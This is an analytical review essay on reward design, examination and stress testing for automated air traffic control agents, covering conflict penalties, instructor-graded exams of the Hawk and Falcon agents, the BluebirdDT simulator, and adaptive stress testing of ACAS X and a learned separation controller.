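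Aziz and Wei instead based their conflict penalty on the time to a predicted loss of separation. This penalty distinguishes a head-on pair from a slow overtake at the same distance, which Carvell and colleagues' term can rate almost equally. But it is the same for a predicted miss of 4.9 nautical miles as for a predicted collision if separation would be lost at the same moment. Rating urgency by distance matters little with two identical aircraft at one level, but it could matter in traffic of mixed speeds.

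### Bonuses and weights

When the episode ends, the agent receives 5 points for each of three criteria it has met:

- the aircraft left the sector at the right exit and level
- they stayed inside the sector's boundaries
- each received fewer than 30 instructions.

Meeting all three earns another 20 points, for a total of 35. The weights for the two lateral tasks are as follows.

| Reward term | Navigation only | Navigation and avoidance |
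|---|---|---|
| Distance from centreline | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Damping | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Safety | 0 | 2.0 |
| Terminal bonuses | 1.0 | 1.0 |

To teach the network avoidance, Carvell and colleagues first trained it for 2 million steps without the safety term, so that it learned to follow routes, and then for 30 million steps with the term.

### Merging a burst into one clearance

Damping produces bursts of instructions, and a pilot who heard "turn right 10 degrees" seven times in 42 seconds would reasonably be confused. Action stacking combines each burst into a single clearance without changing the training. When the policy outputs a turn, the program updates the instructed heading, keeps both aircraft where they are, and runs the network again. It repeats this as long as the network selects the same turn for the same aircraft, then issues one instruction for the total.

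This works partly because an aircraft needs more than one step to turn 10 degrees. During a burst of instructions, the instructed heading stays ahead of the actual one and the aircraft turns continuously, so a single 70-degree clearance should give nearly the same path. But the network's inputs differ slightly from those in training, where an aircraft at 480 knots moves 0.8 nautical miles between instructions. With the aircraft's position frozen, the network may stop the turn earlier or later, so a stacked policy needs its own safety test.

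The same method works for altitude. In a separate task with one aircraft, a policy that could only order changes of 1,000 feet issued 15 climb instructions in a row, and stacking merged them into one.

### Fewer instructions, until the aircraft have to avoid each other

Carvell and colleagues compared the five-action policies with policies that could order any turn up to 90 degrees in one step, which takes 37 actions for two aircraft. Each figure is the total number of instructions to both aircraft, averaged over 100 episodes.

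| Policy | Instructions per episode | Episodes with a loss of separation |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation, no damping | 113.0 | not reported |
| Navigation, damping | 14.5 | not reported |
| Navigation, damping and stacking | 7.2 | not reported |
| Navigation, 37 actions | 6.3 | not reported |
| Avoidance, damping and stacking | 81.2 | 1 |
| Avoidance, 37 actions | 126.3 | 9 |

Without damping, the navigation policy kept alternating between left and right turns to hold the centreline, which left no instructions to stack. With damping, its instructions fell by 87%, from 113 to 14.5, and stacking halved the remainder. The undamped policy also trained without the bonus for issuing fewer than 30 instructions, so the 87% drop reflects both the damping and the bonus.

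With the safety term added, the mean number of instructions rose from 7.2 to 81.2 (standard deviation 13.2), even with stacking. This is one every 22 seconds over the half hour, or about twice that rate if the aircraft crossed the sector in 15 minutes, as they would at 480 knots. No controller could keep up this rate with a full sector. Carvell and colleagues illustrate the avoidance policy with an encounter between aircraft on opposite routes, which took seven instructions and kept them 18 nautical miles apart. That encounter can't be typical, because seven is far below the mean.

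The damping weight doesn't obviously explain the increase. Under the training reward, 81 clearances on separate steps would lose at least 24 points to the damping penalty, compared with about 12 for seven isolated ones. A policy that issued fewer clearances but kept the aircraft equally safe and on course would score higher, so training probably didn't find one. The missing relative heading may be one reason, since a network that can't determine whether a conflict exists has to keep adjusting.

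The comparison of 1 loss with 9 favours the smaller action space, but it covers only one trained policy of each kind, with 100 episodes each. Carvell and colleagues limit their claim to a fixed amount of training, which took about 60 hours on a modern server. The results don't show how many episodes would have had a loss if the agent had ignored the other aircraft. Some pairs of random routes never bring the aircraft close together, so without this baseline a reader can't tell how many conflicts the agent resolved. The results also omit losses for the same avoidance policy without stacking, which would show whether merging turns affects safety.

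### A bonus that ignores separation

None of the three terminal criteria concerns separation, so an agent can lose separation and still collect all 35 points. Ten steps at 3 nautical miles incur

10 × 2.0 × (1 − 3/150) × exp(−(3/5)²) ≈ 13.7 points

in safety penalties. Missing just one criterion costs 25 points, because the agent also forfeits the joint bonus. Leaving out discounting and the other terms, a flight that meets every criterion but loses separation for a minute scores 35 − 13.7 = 21.3. A flight that stays separated but leaves the sector's boundaries scores 10.

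Discounting shrinks the bonus because it arrives at the end. With a discount factor of 0.99, the values at the start of the loss are as follows.

| Steps from the start of the loss to the end | Full bonus | Cost of missing one criterion | Ten-step loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 21.2 | 15.1 | 13.1 |
| 100 | 12.8 | 9.2 | 13.1 |
| 200 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 13.1 |

The full bonus outweighs the loss only in the last 98 steps of the episode, or just under ten minutes, and the 25 points for one criterion outweigh it only in the last 64 steps. If the episode runs for all 300 steps and the aircraft meet in the middle of the sector after about 75, the bonus has little effect.

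The penalties before the loss matter too. If the predicted smallest distance is 3 nautical miles, each step of the final approach adds a penalty of about 1.3. If the agent could have resolved a conflict more than about nine steps before the loss, the total penalty for not doing so exceeds the 25 points, even without discounting. The bonus could change the decision only if a conflict appeared near the end of the episode and the agent could keep the aircraft apart only by missing its exit or leaving the sector. Two aircraft in airways 20 nautical miles wide usually have room to turn. In busy traffic there may be less room, and a turn to avoid one conflict can create another at short range.

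The trained avoidance policy probably seldom earned the full bonus, which requires fewer than 30 instructions per aircraft. That allows at most 58 for the pair, and the policy averaged 81.2. An agent that always misses this criterion can earn only 10 points from the other two, less than the ten-step loss even without discounting. A better agent that learned to issue few instructions could also earn the other 25 points, so the same reward would give it a stronger incentive to accept a late loss of separation.

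Carvell and colleagues chose the weights by testing different configurations and monitoring the three terminal criteria. As described, this process set the safety weight to 2.0 without measuring safety. Adding "no loss of separation" as a fourth criterion would help with both problems. A flight that lost separation for ten steps would then forfeit 25 points and score 1.3 even if it met every other criterion, compared with 15 for a flight that kept separation but missed one of the others.

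### The dispute over penalising only losses

Carvell and colleagues object to rewards that penalise only actual losses of separation, because they allow decisions that controllers would judge extremely unsafe. Suppose a controller leaves two aircraft on a collision course and turns one away a minute before they would lose separation. The reward is perfect because no loss occurs, but a radio failure during the wait could have been fatal. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) explains that NATS teaches its trainees to aim for ensured separation.

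The NATS and Turing Institute researchers cite as an example the conflict resolver in *Automating the Resolution of Flight Conflicts*, by Vouros, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2022). They praise its wide choice of actions and realistic traffic but describe its reward as penalising only losses of separation. The published formula subtracts 5 for each loss of separation and also 10 for each alert, which is a conflict predicted within a short time, for example 10 seconds. Two aircraft meeting head-on at 480 knots each close the gap between them by 2.7 nautical miles in 10 seconds, so an alert would begin when they were less than 8 nautical miles apart. The criticism is inexact but mostly holds if the alert horizon is that short.

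The weights are also a concern. A change of horizontal speed carries a penalty of 1, while one alert and one loss of separation together carry a penalty of 15 if each counts once. Without discounting, the resolver should therefore change speed only when that cuts the risk by more than about 7 percentage points.

Vouros and colleagues wanted a system to which controllers would be comfortable handing over control, and they thought this required good solutions and transparency about what the system predicted. Carvell and colleagues' experiment doesn't address these aims. In Vouros and colleagues' system, each flight is an agent that can change level, course or speed, or fly directly to a later waypoint. A network passes information between flights in conflict. The system looks for conflicts up to ten minutes ahead and shows controllers the extra distance each solution adds and any new conflicts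 it would create. So the policy has information about distant conflicts, even though the reward doesn't penalise them until they become alerts.

The agent trained on 36 scenarios of recorded traffic near Barcelona. It then resolved 90% of the conflicts in six other scenarios, with an average of 2.5 actions and 0.35 extra nautical miles per scenario. An earlier version trained on 30 of the scenarios had resolved 67%. Six scenarios are too few to establish how safe the agent is.

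Controllers later tried the resolver in simulations of two Madrid sectors. Valle, Lema and colleagues report in *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain* that controllers tended to accept its solutions if these removed the conflict, even when they would have chosen differently. Papadopoulos, Bastas and colleagues (2024) report in *Deep reinforcement learning in service of air traffic controllers* that controllers validated the system, by then called ResoLver, in simulated real-world settings.

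This acceptance counts somewhat against the claim that controllers would find such decisions extremely unsafe. But the controllers also said they often had very little time between the detection of a conflict and its resolution, which ensured separation is supposed to prevent. Neither Valle and colleagues nor Carvell and colleagues report how often the aircraft would have stayed apart without another instruction. Carvell and colleagues trained their agent with a penalty on predicted separation, but the safety results they report are the smallest distance between aircraft in each episode and the number of actual losses of separation.

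## Testing machines with the trainee controllers' examination

The instructors who examine trainee controllers at NATS already judge whether separation is ensured. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, published in January 2026, Carvell and colleagues adapted the trainees' first course and its examination for software, under the name Machine Basic Training. Both of the agents they examined failed on safety, although neither lost separation.

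Neither Hawk nor Falcon uses reinforcement learning. Hawk follows rules that its developers wrote after interviewing controllers, and Falcon searches for a plan that scores well on a written objective. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes the project's PPO agent, which was trained in the same simulator but did not take the examination. The results still matter for reward design because a reward that penalises only losses of separation would have given both Hawk and Falcon a perfect safety score, and the instructors' comments show what such a reward misses. Falcon's objective also serves the same purpose as a reward, so Falcon's marks show what that objective left out.

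### The course and the examination

Every new NATS trainee takes the five-month Area Basic course. Besides classroom study, trainees control traffic in about 30 simulated exercises set in an invented sector called Medway, giving instructions by voice to staff who play the pilots. Instructors grade the trainees on safety, controlling, planning, coordination with neighbouring sectors, communication and human factors. The course objectives come from UK regulation, and practical exercises cover 39 of them.

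In 15 workshops with controllers and instructors, the team worked out which objectives suit a machine, and left out communication and human factors. Agents send their instructions as text, and the simulator accepts several at once, so an agent isn't penalised for crowding the radio frequency. The examination therefore doesn't directly test the main weakness of the project's action-stacking agent, the number of instructions it issues, which averaged 81 in half an hour. An instructor might still mark the agent down for this under "controlling".

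Developers can run the practice exercises as often as they like. The examination consists of three 30-minute exercises that they don't see beforehand. An instructor watches each run, writes a report and marks each competency on a four-point scale. A certified assessor then considers the three reports together and grades each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate must be graded satisfactory in every competency to pass. There is no fixed pass mark, and a small isolated error is unlikely to fail a candidate, though a repeated one may.

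| Agent and date | Graded satisfactory | Graded unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

Falcon represents each aircraft's plan as a series of waypoints and levels. An evolutionary algorithm tries random variations of the plan and builds on the better ones. Each plan must meet the agreed exit conditions, and Falcon's coordination was perfect. Its controlling marks were lower than Hawk's because it used highly optimised paths rather than the orderly, repeatable techniques that the college teaches, for which its objective apparently had no term.

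In January, Hawk missed three exit levels, one by so much that it affected two other sectors. Its developers changed the rules to give exit levels more priority, detect conflicts earlier and position aircraft ahead of time. In August, every aircraft left at its agreed level. The paper doesn't report whether the August test used the same three exercises. If it did, the developers already knew a good deal about them from the January reports.

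Pepper, Keane and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*, describe Hawk as close to a passing grade in August. That is true by count, since Hawk achieved three of the four competencies, but the one it lacked matters most.

An article from CANSO, the trade body for air navigation service providers, attributes one agent's difficulties to a lack of processing power rather than to its method. This kind of fault can easily go unnoticed in reinforcement learning, because a training simulator normally waits for the agent's decision before moving the aircraft.

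### Separation kept but not ensured

The assessor found multiple scenarios in which Falcon did not ensure safety. The comments on Hawk list six failures to ensure separation and one unsafe clearance that Hawk later corrected with new headings. These seven faults occurred over three half-hour exercises, or about one every 13 minutes.

Carvell and colleagues illustrate the idea with two flights, BAW123 and AEU666, whose paths conflict. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AEU666 is level at 33,000 feet and the pilots of BAW123 want to climb from 29,000 to 35,000 feet. Their tracks cross, and they will come within 5 nautical miles of each other in four minutes. BAW123 normally climbs at 2,000 feet per minute, so it should reach 34,000 feet, safely above AEU666, with a minute and a half to spare.

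A controller who clears BAW123 straight to 35,000 feet is relying on that climb rate. If the aircraft is heavy and manages only 1,000 feet per minute, it will be at exactly 33,000 feet when it comes within 5 nautical miles of AEU666. The same happens if the pilot starts the climb two minutes late. Clearing BAW123 to 32,000 feet first, then higher once AEU666 has passed, keeps them separated at any climb rate, even if the radio fails.

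If BAW123 climbs normally, neither clearance leads to a loss of separation. A reward that penalises only such losses gives both clearances the same safety score, and any term for delay or fuel then favours the direct climb. More training won't correct this if the simulated aircraft always climbs as expected. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) notes that the college's simulations lack the uncertainty about aircraft performance found in real traffic. An agent trained on them could learn that the direct climb always works.

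The predicted-separation penalty in the action-stacking agent's reward doesn't solve the problem either, because it uses only one projection of each path. A vertical version that assumed the normal climb rate would predict BAW123 passing safely above.

### What a reward would have to measure

To capture the difference, the reward must account for what would happen if the controller issued no further instructions. After each clearance, the simulator could run many possible futures with different climb rates, winds and pilot delays, and record q, the share in which any pair of aircraft loses separation. If the climb is slow enough in one future in twenty, q is 5% for the direct clearance and 0 for the stepped one. The reward would then penalise q, whether or not a loss follows.

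Keane and colleagues describe a metric of this kind, "technical safety". It widens the usual conflict predictions with large uncertainty bounds and checks that separation will hold without further intervention. Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, build a similar check into a rule-based planner called Mallard. Before accepting a plan, Mallard is meant to simulate it under normal conditions, varied wind, delayed pilot responses, and 15 minutes of lost communication in which every aircraft continues on its last clearance. If the plan fails any of these tests, Mallard tries another manoeuvre and tests the whole sector again. Mallard has so far been tested only in simplified scenarios, in airspace where fixed parallel lanes leave far fewer choices than usual.

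Kent and colleagues criticise rule-based agents that treat a standard manoeuvre as safe because the geometry looks familiar. The manoeuvre can resolve one conflict but create a worse one later. A learned policy can make the same mistake if its training rarely included these later conflicts.

The term would have to go into the base reward. Using −q as a shaping potential would give the agent earlier feedback, but potential-based shaping doesn't change the ranking of policies, so the direct climb would still score higher. A penalty on q at every step would change the ranking and would also encourage the agent to settle conflicts early, which discounting discourages. The designer would still have to decide how much extra fuel or delay to accept for a one-point reduction in q.

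Such a reward could take a long time to compute. The project's simulator runs one sector at about 50 times real time, so a half-hour exercise takes 36 seconds. If it also simulated twenty 15-minute futures at every six-second step, the exercise would take about 30 hours. Checking only after a new clearance, or projecting paths without the full simulator, would cut that time considerably.

The check would pass clearances that an instructor would reject if the futures it considered included only mild variations. Adding enough extreme variations, however, might leave a busy sector with no acceptable clearance, and the agent would learn little from a penalty it could never avoid.

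### How far instructors agree

All these safety grades depend on human judgement, so Carvell and colleagues tested its consistency. They replayed 19 scenarios of about 30 minutes each, some controlled by human trainees and some by agents. At least seven instructors marked each scenario independently.

The mean Spearman correlation between two instructors' rankings of the same runs was 0.59, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Kendall's W, which measures agreement across the whole group from 0 to 1, was 0.64. The second figure adds little evidence to the first, since with seven instructors and no ties a W of 0.64 implies a mean Spearman correlation of 0.58. When the researchers shuffled each instructor's marks at random, agreement fell far below the measured values.

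So the instructors were clearly responding to something in common, and they marked machines as consistently as they marked humans. But a correlation of 0.59 means that one instructor's ranking accounts for only about a third of the variation in another's. By the standard formula, averaging the marks of seven such instructors would raise the reliability to about 0.91. In the actual examination, one instructor marks each run, so the written evidence and the assessor's review have to make up for the noise in that instructor's marks. The study didn't test whether two assessors reading the same reports would reach the same grade.

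Examiners could mark consistently and still misjudge how safe a machine would be in service. Checking this would require comparing its examination grades with its later performance, which nobody can do yet.

### The simulator behind the examination

The agents took the examination in BluebirdDT. Its developers call it a digital twin, meaning a simulation built from and updated with data on the real system. It represents the airspace of the London Area Control Centre and draws on data from more than 20 million flights since 2016. It can replay recorded traffic around a chosen sector while an agent controls the aircraft inside that sector. According to Aerospace America, the project planned a 2026 experiment in which an agent would receive live traffic information.

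For the examination, BluebirdDT copies the college's simulator. To check the copy, the researchers gave BluebirdDT the clearances that trainees had issued in recorded exercises and compared the resulting paths.

| Examination exercise | Recorded runs | Aircraft within the error limits | Mean horizontal error | Mean vertical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 100% | 0.25 nautical miles | 10 feet |
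| 2 | 16 | 97.9% | 0.26 nautical miles | 32 feet |
| 3 | 12 | 92.1% | 0.17 nautical miles | 37 feet |

Instructors suggested the limits of 2.5 nautical miles and 500 feet, judging that smaller errors were unlikely to change which aircraft conflict. Each limit is half a separation minimum, so in the worst case the combined error of two aircraft could equal the whole minimum. The mean errors were about a tenth of the limits or less, and the researchers checked the outlying aircraft by hand. Pepper and colleagues report that mean errors were also well below the limits in all 31 practice exercises. This is good evidence that the agents and human trainees faced nearly the same problems, at least when their clearances were similar.

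Real traffic is harder to reproduce because controllers don't have data on an aircraft's weight or how its airline prefers it to climb. The usual performance model, EUROCONTROL's BADA, gives one path for each aircraft type and set of conditions. BluebirdDT keeps BADA's energy equations but learns the variation in thrust, drag and airspeed from recorded flights. It can then generate the many plausible climbs or descents that a reward based on q would need.

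Pepper and colleagues tested the average prediction on descending Boeing 737-800s and found a mean error in descent rate of 566 feet per minute, compared with 1,009 for BADA. If an error of 566 feet per minute persisted, it would use up 1,000 feet of vertical separation in under two minutes, so a single predicted path from even the better model can't ensure separation. The improvement may also look somewhat larger than it would on new data, because the test week began on 1 July 2019 and Keane and colleagues give July to September 2019 as the training period.

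Keane and colleagues have begun an assurance case for BluebirdDT, a structured argument that links each claim to evidence and states the assumptions behind it. The top-level claim is that the simulator is accurate and realistic enough for its intended uses. Four lines of argument, divided into eleven main claims, support it. They cover the data, the simulated airspace, the predicted paths and the connection to agents, and each line depends on the one before. For example, if the radar data are wrong, a predicted path that matches them is not evidence of accuracy.

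They don't yet claim to have assured the simulator. Some of the evidence still lacks a pass mark. For the times that descending 737s take to reach the bottom of their descent, the largest gap between the simulated and real cumulative distributions is 0.158, but no threshold says whether that is close enough. Holding patterns and some conditional clearances are missing too. It is also an open question whether one can assure the simulator separately from an agent, since an agent may steer traffic into situations that no recorded flight covers. (The rules for approving an agent for live traffic are a further matter.)

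The case calls for testing agents on all 12 versions of the Medway examination, not just three exercises. It also calls for agents to keep the separation minimum at all times and to match experienced controllers on the other metrics. Keane and colleagues suggest setting the relative weights of some metrics partly by learning how those metrics relate to instructors' marks.

### Rewarding an agent for resembling a controller

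Another approach builds the reward from controllers' own solutions. In *An Interactive Conflict Solver for Learning Air Traffic Conflict Resolutions*, Tran, Pham and colleagues showed one controller 500 conflicts, each between two aircraft with three others nearby. The controller resolved each by dragging a turning point on one aircraft's route until the display showed no conflict. An actor-critic agent was then trained on 400 of these scenarios and tested on the remaining 100.

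The agent chooses a turning point and receives a penalty with two parts. The first has a weight of 1,000 and depends on how far any predicted separation falls below the minimum. The second has a weight of 1.5 and depends on the distance between the agent's turning point and the controller's, adding about 10 points per nautical mile.

In the test, more than 65% of the agent's resolutions had a penalty below 100. Tran and colleagues interpret the rest as valid but different from the controller's, reasoning that an invalid resolution would have a penalty of at least 1,000, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. Its safety part is an exponential function that starts from zero at the separation minimum, so a small shortfall gives a small penalty. With a minimum of 5 nautical miles, a predicted separation of 4.9 adds only about 20 points. An invalid turning point half a mile from the controller's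 would have a total penalty of 25, less than the 30 for a valid one 3 miles away.

The controller's turning point was legal and still has the lowest penalty, so a perfect agent would choose it. The trade-off matters because a trained network only gets close to perfect, and training ended an episode as soon as the penalty fell below 100. Adding a fixed penalty for any shortfall would remove the problem.

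The similarity term also penalises some good solutions. If the controller directed an aircraft behind the other one, an equally safe turn on the other side might be 30 miles away and lose the agent 300 points. Because all the examples came from one person, the agent may have learned personal habits as well as good practice.

### Do controllers prefer their own solutions?

MAHALO, a European research project, tested whether controllers accept advice more readily when it resembles their own decisions. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues report simulations with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, and analyse data from 32 of them. Each controller first resolved 36 conflicts by hand. Some weeks later, they responded to three kinds of advice: personal advice based on the controller's own earlier choices, group advice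 based on everyone's, and optimised advice that used no human data. Each kind came with one of three levels of explanation, and each controller saw all nine combinations in two scenarios.

Only the optimised advice came from reinforcement learning. An agent adjusted the look-ahead time and separation distance of MVP, the geometric method that Ribeiro and colleagues also tuned, to avoid losses of separation while keeping detours small. The group advice came from a network that learned to copy recorded choices. There was too little data to train a network for each person, so the researchers built the personal advice from patterns in each controller's decisions.

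| Trial and angle between the aircraft | Separation that the optimised advice aimed for | Advice with the highest agreement ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68° | 6.6 nautical miles | Optimised |
| Italy, 134° | 7.7 nautical miles | Depended on the explanation |
| Sweden, 68° | 10.7 nautical miles | Personal and optimised |
| Sweden, 134° | 10.5 nautical miles | Personal and group |

Personal advice did not consistently do better than optimised advice. In the first Italian scenario, with the least explanation, controllers rated the personal advice as less like their own preference than the optimised advice. Most controllers had solved the same conflict inconsistently when they met it repeatedly, changing which aircraft they turned, in which direction or by how much. A reward that measures distance from "the controller's solution" is poorly defined if the controller would choose differently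 the next time.

Controllers generally responded better to optimised advice when its separation margin was close to the one they usually kept. In the second Swedish scenario, when given the fullest explanation, the controllers whose habits differed most from the advice cut its margin by a median of 3.24 nautical miles. Fuller explanations didn't increase acceptance overall, perhaps because they made an unwelcome margin easier to spot.

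An agent rewarded for acceptance would therefore learn to offer such controllers smaller margins. This may be reasonable, since 10.5 nautical miles is more than twice the legal minimum and a wide detour can disturb other traffic. But Westin and colleagues measured only agreement, workload and changes to the advice, so we can't tell from their results whether the popular margins were large enough to maintain separation without another instruction if an aircraft turned slowly or a radio failed.

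Hawk gives a stronger reason to doubt that controlling like a human makes a machine safe. Its rules came from experts, and by August instructors found its controlling technique satisfactory, but they still failed it for not ensuring separation. A machine can copy the instructions controllers give without copying the checks they make first.

Instructors' safety reports might be a better source for a reward than controllers' solutions, because they identify clearances that failed to ensure separation even when nothing went wrong. BluebirdDT holds logs of the college's exercises from 2024 and 2025, so a reward model could learn from many trainees' mistakes as well as a few agents'. But an agent trained against such a model would search for clearances the model rates as safe, including any it rates wrongly. Instructors would therefore have to keep examining the agent's new behaviour during training.

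## Searching for failures: stress tests and run-time checks of a learned separation controller

Hawk and Falcon each faced three half-hour exercises. A controller could pass all three and still fail in a situation that none of them contained, and random simulation might need millions of encounters to produce that situation once. In a stress test, a second program, the tester, searches for such situations. It controls events that the simulator normally leaves to chance, such as when another pilot turns, and learns by trial and error which choices make the controller fail. The tester also needs a reward, and a badly designed one leads it to find failures that don't matter in practice.

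### How adaptive stress testing works

A tester with enough freedom can nearly always cause a failure, for example by making an oncoming car swerve across the road too late for any driver to avoid it. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) therefore searches for the most likely failure.

At each step of a simulated encounter, the tester picks a disturbance x, for example a change in the other aircraft's climb rate. A statistical model of real traffic gives the likelihood p(x | s) of that disturbance in the current state s. The system under test reacts as it normally would, and the simulator moves on one step. The run ends at a failure or after a fixed number of steps. The tester receives

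- log p(x | s) at each step before the end
- R_E, a constant of zero or more, if the run ends in a failure
- −d if the run ends without one, where d is the miss distance, a measure of how close the run came to a failure.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among the paths that end in a failure, the most likely one has the highest return. Rewards are not discounted because discounting would break this equivalence. The miss distance lets the tester measure its progress before it has found any failure.

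R_E has to be large enough, though. Suppose an intruder on a fixed route holds its speed with probability 0.98 at each step, and speeds up or slows down with probability 0.01 each. (The numbers are invented.) Over 100 steps, three possible paths have these returns, with d in nautical miles:

| Path | Sum of the logarithms | Return with R_E = 0 | Return with R_E = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No speed changes, misses by 4 nautical miles | −2.0 | −6.0 | −6.0 |
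| 3 speed changes, failure | −15.8 | −15.8 | 984.2 |
| 30 speed changes, failure | −139.6 | −139.6 | 860.4 |

When R_E is 0, the tester ranks the uneventful flight highest and reports no failure, although three speed changes would cause one. When R_E is 1,000, both failures rank above the uneventful flight, and the more likely failure ranks highest. Without the logarithms, the two failures would tie and the tester would return whichever it found first, even though the one with 30 speed changes is less likely by a factor of more than 10⁵³.

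The ranking of failures can also depend on the choice of units. For a continuous disturbance such as vertical acceleration, p is a probability density, and measuring the acceleration in metres instead of feet multiplies p by 3.28. That adds 1.19 to the reward at every step, so a failure that takes ten steps longer than another gains about 12 more, which can reverse their order.

Lee and colleagues received the ACAS X prototype as a compiled program whose internal state the tester could neither read nor reset, so they let the tester choose seeds for the simulator's random number generator. Each seed fixes the next disturbance, so the tester can replay a list of seeds to recreate an encounter up to any moment, then try a different continuation. Monte Carlo tree search decides where to branch. It mostly returns to sequences of initial seeds that have scored well, with a bonus for those it has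 rarely tried.

With the same computing time on a laptop, plain random simulation found no near mid-air collisions (NMACs) in 100 encounters, while the tree search found more the longer it ran. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs*, Lipkis, Lee and colleagues later tested a prototype of the small-drone version of ACAS X using PPO instead of the tree search, and PPO did significantly better. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) report in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that other researchers have since applied the method to cars, flight management systems and language models. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes its use for ships.

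### NMACs in the ACAS X prototypes

Lee and colleagues ran 100 searches for failures in a prototype of ACAS Xa, each from a different starting position drawn from Lincoln Laboratory's encounter model. Both aircraft carried the system. Each search simulated its encounter 2,000 times, for up to 50 seconds each time. The sensors had no noise, and the pilots always followed advisories, responding five seconds after the first and three seconds after any later one. The tester controlled the aircraft's motion only where no advisory governed it.

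Eighteen searches found an NMAC. Lee and colleagues sorted these by hand into a few kinds:

- The aircraft crossed in altitude during the five-second delay, so one began its climb from underneath the other.
- One aircraft turned at about 1.5 times the standard rate while the other descended fast.
- A pilot flew against the advisory during the delay, and only then complied.
- Two aircraft were flying level at different altitudes, and one suddenly accelerated vertically toward the other just as they were about to pass.

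Most of the NMACs combined several causes. A failure described as "most likely" is most likely according to the tester's model. The sudden manoeuvres are even rarer than that model predicts, because real pilots receive a traffic alert before the first advisory and the simulator left out the alert's effect on them.

Another 100 searches with three aircraft found 25 NMACs and revealed a fault in the design. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, telling one to climb and the other to descend. An aircraft that receives contradictory messages normally stays level while the others go around it. In the encounters that revealed the fault, all three aircraft received contradictory messages, flew at the same vertical rate and had an NMAC. The development team already knew about this problem, and both the ACAS X and TCAS teams were working on it. The air taxi filter of Choi and colleagues has the same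 weakness, since it also resolves conflicts in pairs.

The 18% and 25% are the shares of searches that succeeded, not estimates of how often ACAS X fails. In almost six million randomly generated encounters, a later prototype had an NMAC in about one of every 5,700. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Corso, Moss and colleagues, treats finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as separate tasks.

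### Comparing ACAS X with TCAS

A regulator deciding whether to replace TCAS with ACAS X needs to know about encounters in which ACAS X fails and TCAS doesn't. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues search for these in *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* by running two simulators from the same seeds, one with each system. The tester gains a reward of R_E if ACAS X fails and loses R_E if TCAS fails. If neither fails, it gains the TCAS miss distance minus the ACAS X miss distance.

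This reward can also rank an encounter in which both systems worked above one in which ACAS X failed. Suppose the aircraft miss each other by 1,000 feet with ACAS X and by 10,000 feet with TCAS. Without the likelihood terms, the reward is 9,000. If ACAS X fails and the aircraft miss each other by 500 feet with TCAS, the reward is R_E + 500. The failure earns the higher reward only if R_E is above 8,500.

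Lee and colleagues searched from 2,700 starting positions and kept the ten best paths from each. They found 28 NMACs that happened with ACAS X but not with TCAS, from 10 starting positions, and 39 that happened with TCAS but not with ACAS X, from 22 starting positions. Comparing the numbers of starting positions is fairer, because several paths from one start may be nearly the same encounter. Large random simulations give firmer evidence. In three sets of these, ACAS X had 17% to 54% fewer NMACs than TCAS.

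In several of the encounters where ACAS X failed, TCAS succeeded because it alerted earlier. ACAS X tends to wait, which avoids needless alerts but leaves too little time when an aircraft is climbing at more than 80 feet per second. TCAS sometimes failed because it reversed its advice just before the aircraft crossed in altitude, so the new advice was wrong by the time the pilots responded. In two encounters, the aircraft crossed in altitude three times before the NMAC.

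These findings went to the ACAS X developers. Lee and colleagues write that the findings contributed to the certification case, which led RTCA to accept the system in September 2018. The stress tests were one of several tools in the FAA's safety validation, so it's hard to say how much they influenced the decision.

### Attacking a learned separation controller

*Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance* (Guo, Brittain and Wei, 2023) applied the idea to DD-MARL, a 2019 controller by Brittain and Wei that preceded D2MAV-A. In each episode, 30 Airbus A320s fly through a sector with two crossing routes, and the controller sets their speeds every 12 seconds. A failure is a loss of separation, which here means that two aircraft are less than 3 nautical miles apart.

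In the first set of tests, the tester takes over one, two or five of the 30 aircraft and speeds them up or slows them down. The tester is a PPO network trained on the combined experience of all its aircraft. It controls different aircraft in each training episode so that it can't memorise an order. The table gives the average number of aircraft that lost separation per episode, over 200 episodes.

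| Aircraft flown by the tester | Learned tester | Random speed changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.02 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 3.89 | 2.12 |
| 5 | 5.30 | 5.20 |

When the learned tester controlled one aircraft, 1.84 of its 2.02 losses per episode were between that aircraft and one under the controller. These figures count each loss twice, once for each aircraft, and a loss ends the tester's flight, so the tester must have succeeded in about 92% of episodes, compared with 52% for random speeds.

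With five aircraft, the learned tester was barely better than chance, causing 4.97 losses of separation compared with 4.53 for the random tester. If each aircraft had done as well as the lone one, the total would have been about nine. In another test, Guo and colleagues made one of the other aircraft "silent", meaning that it received no information about its surroundings and held its speed. A learned tester with five aircraft then raised the total to 9.11. Its losses of separation with normally controlled aircraft rose to 7.41, while the random tester's fell to 3.94. One silent aircraft can hardly explain that, so the first learned tester had probably not learned very well.

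The failures involving silent aircraft are arguably the paper's most useful result. In about half of all episodes, a silent aircraft lost separation with a normally controlled one, whether the tester was learned or random. Silent aircraft hold a constant speed, which is about the easiest behaviour to predict, and the controlled aircraft could apparently still observe it. Simulating a radio failure was enough to expose this weakness without a sophisticated search.

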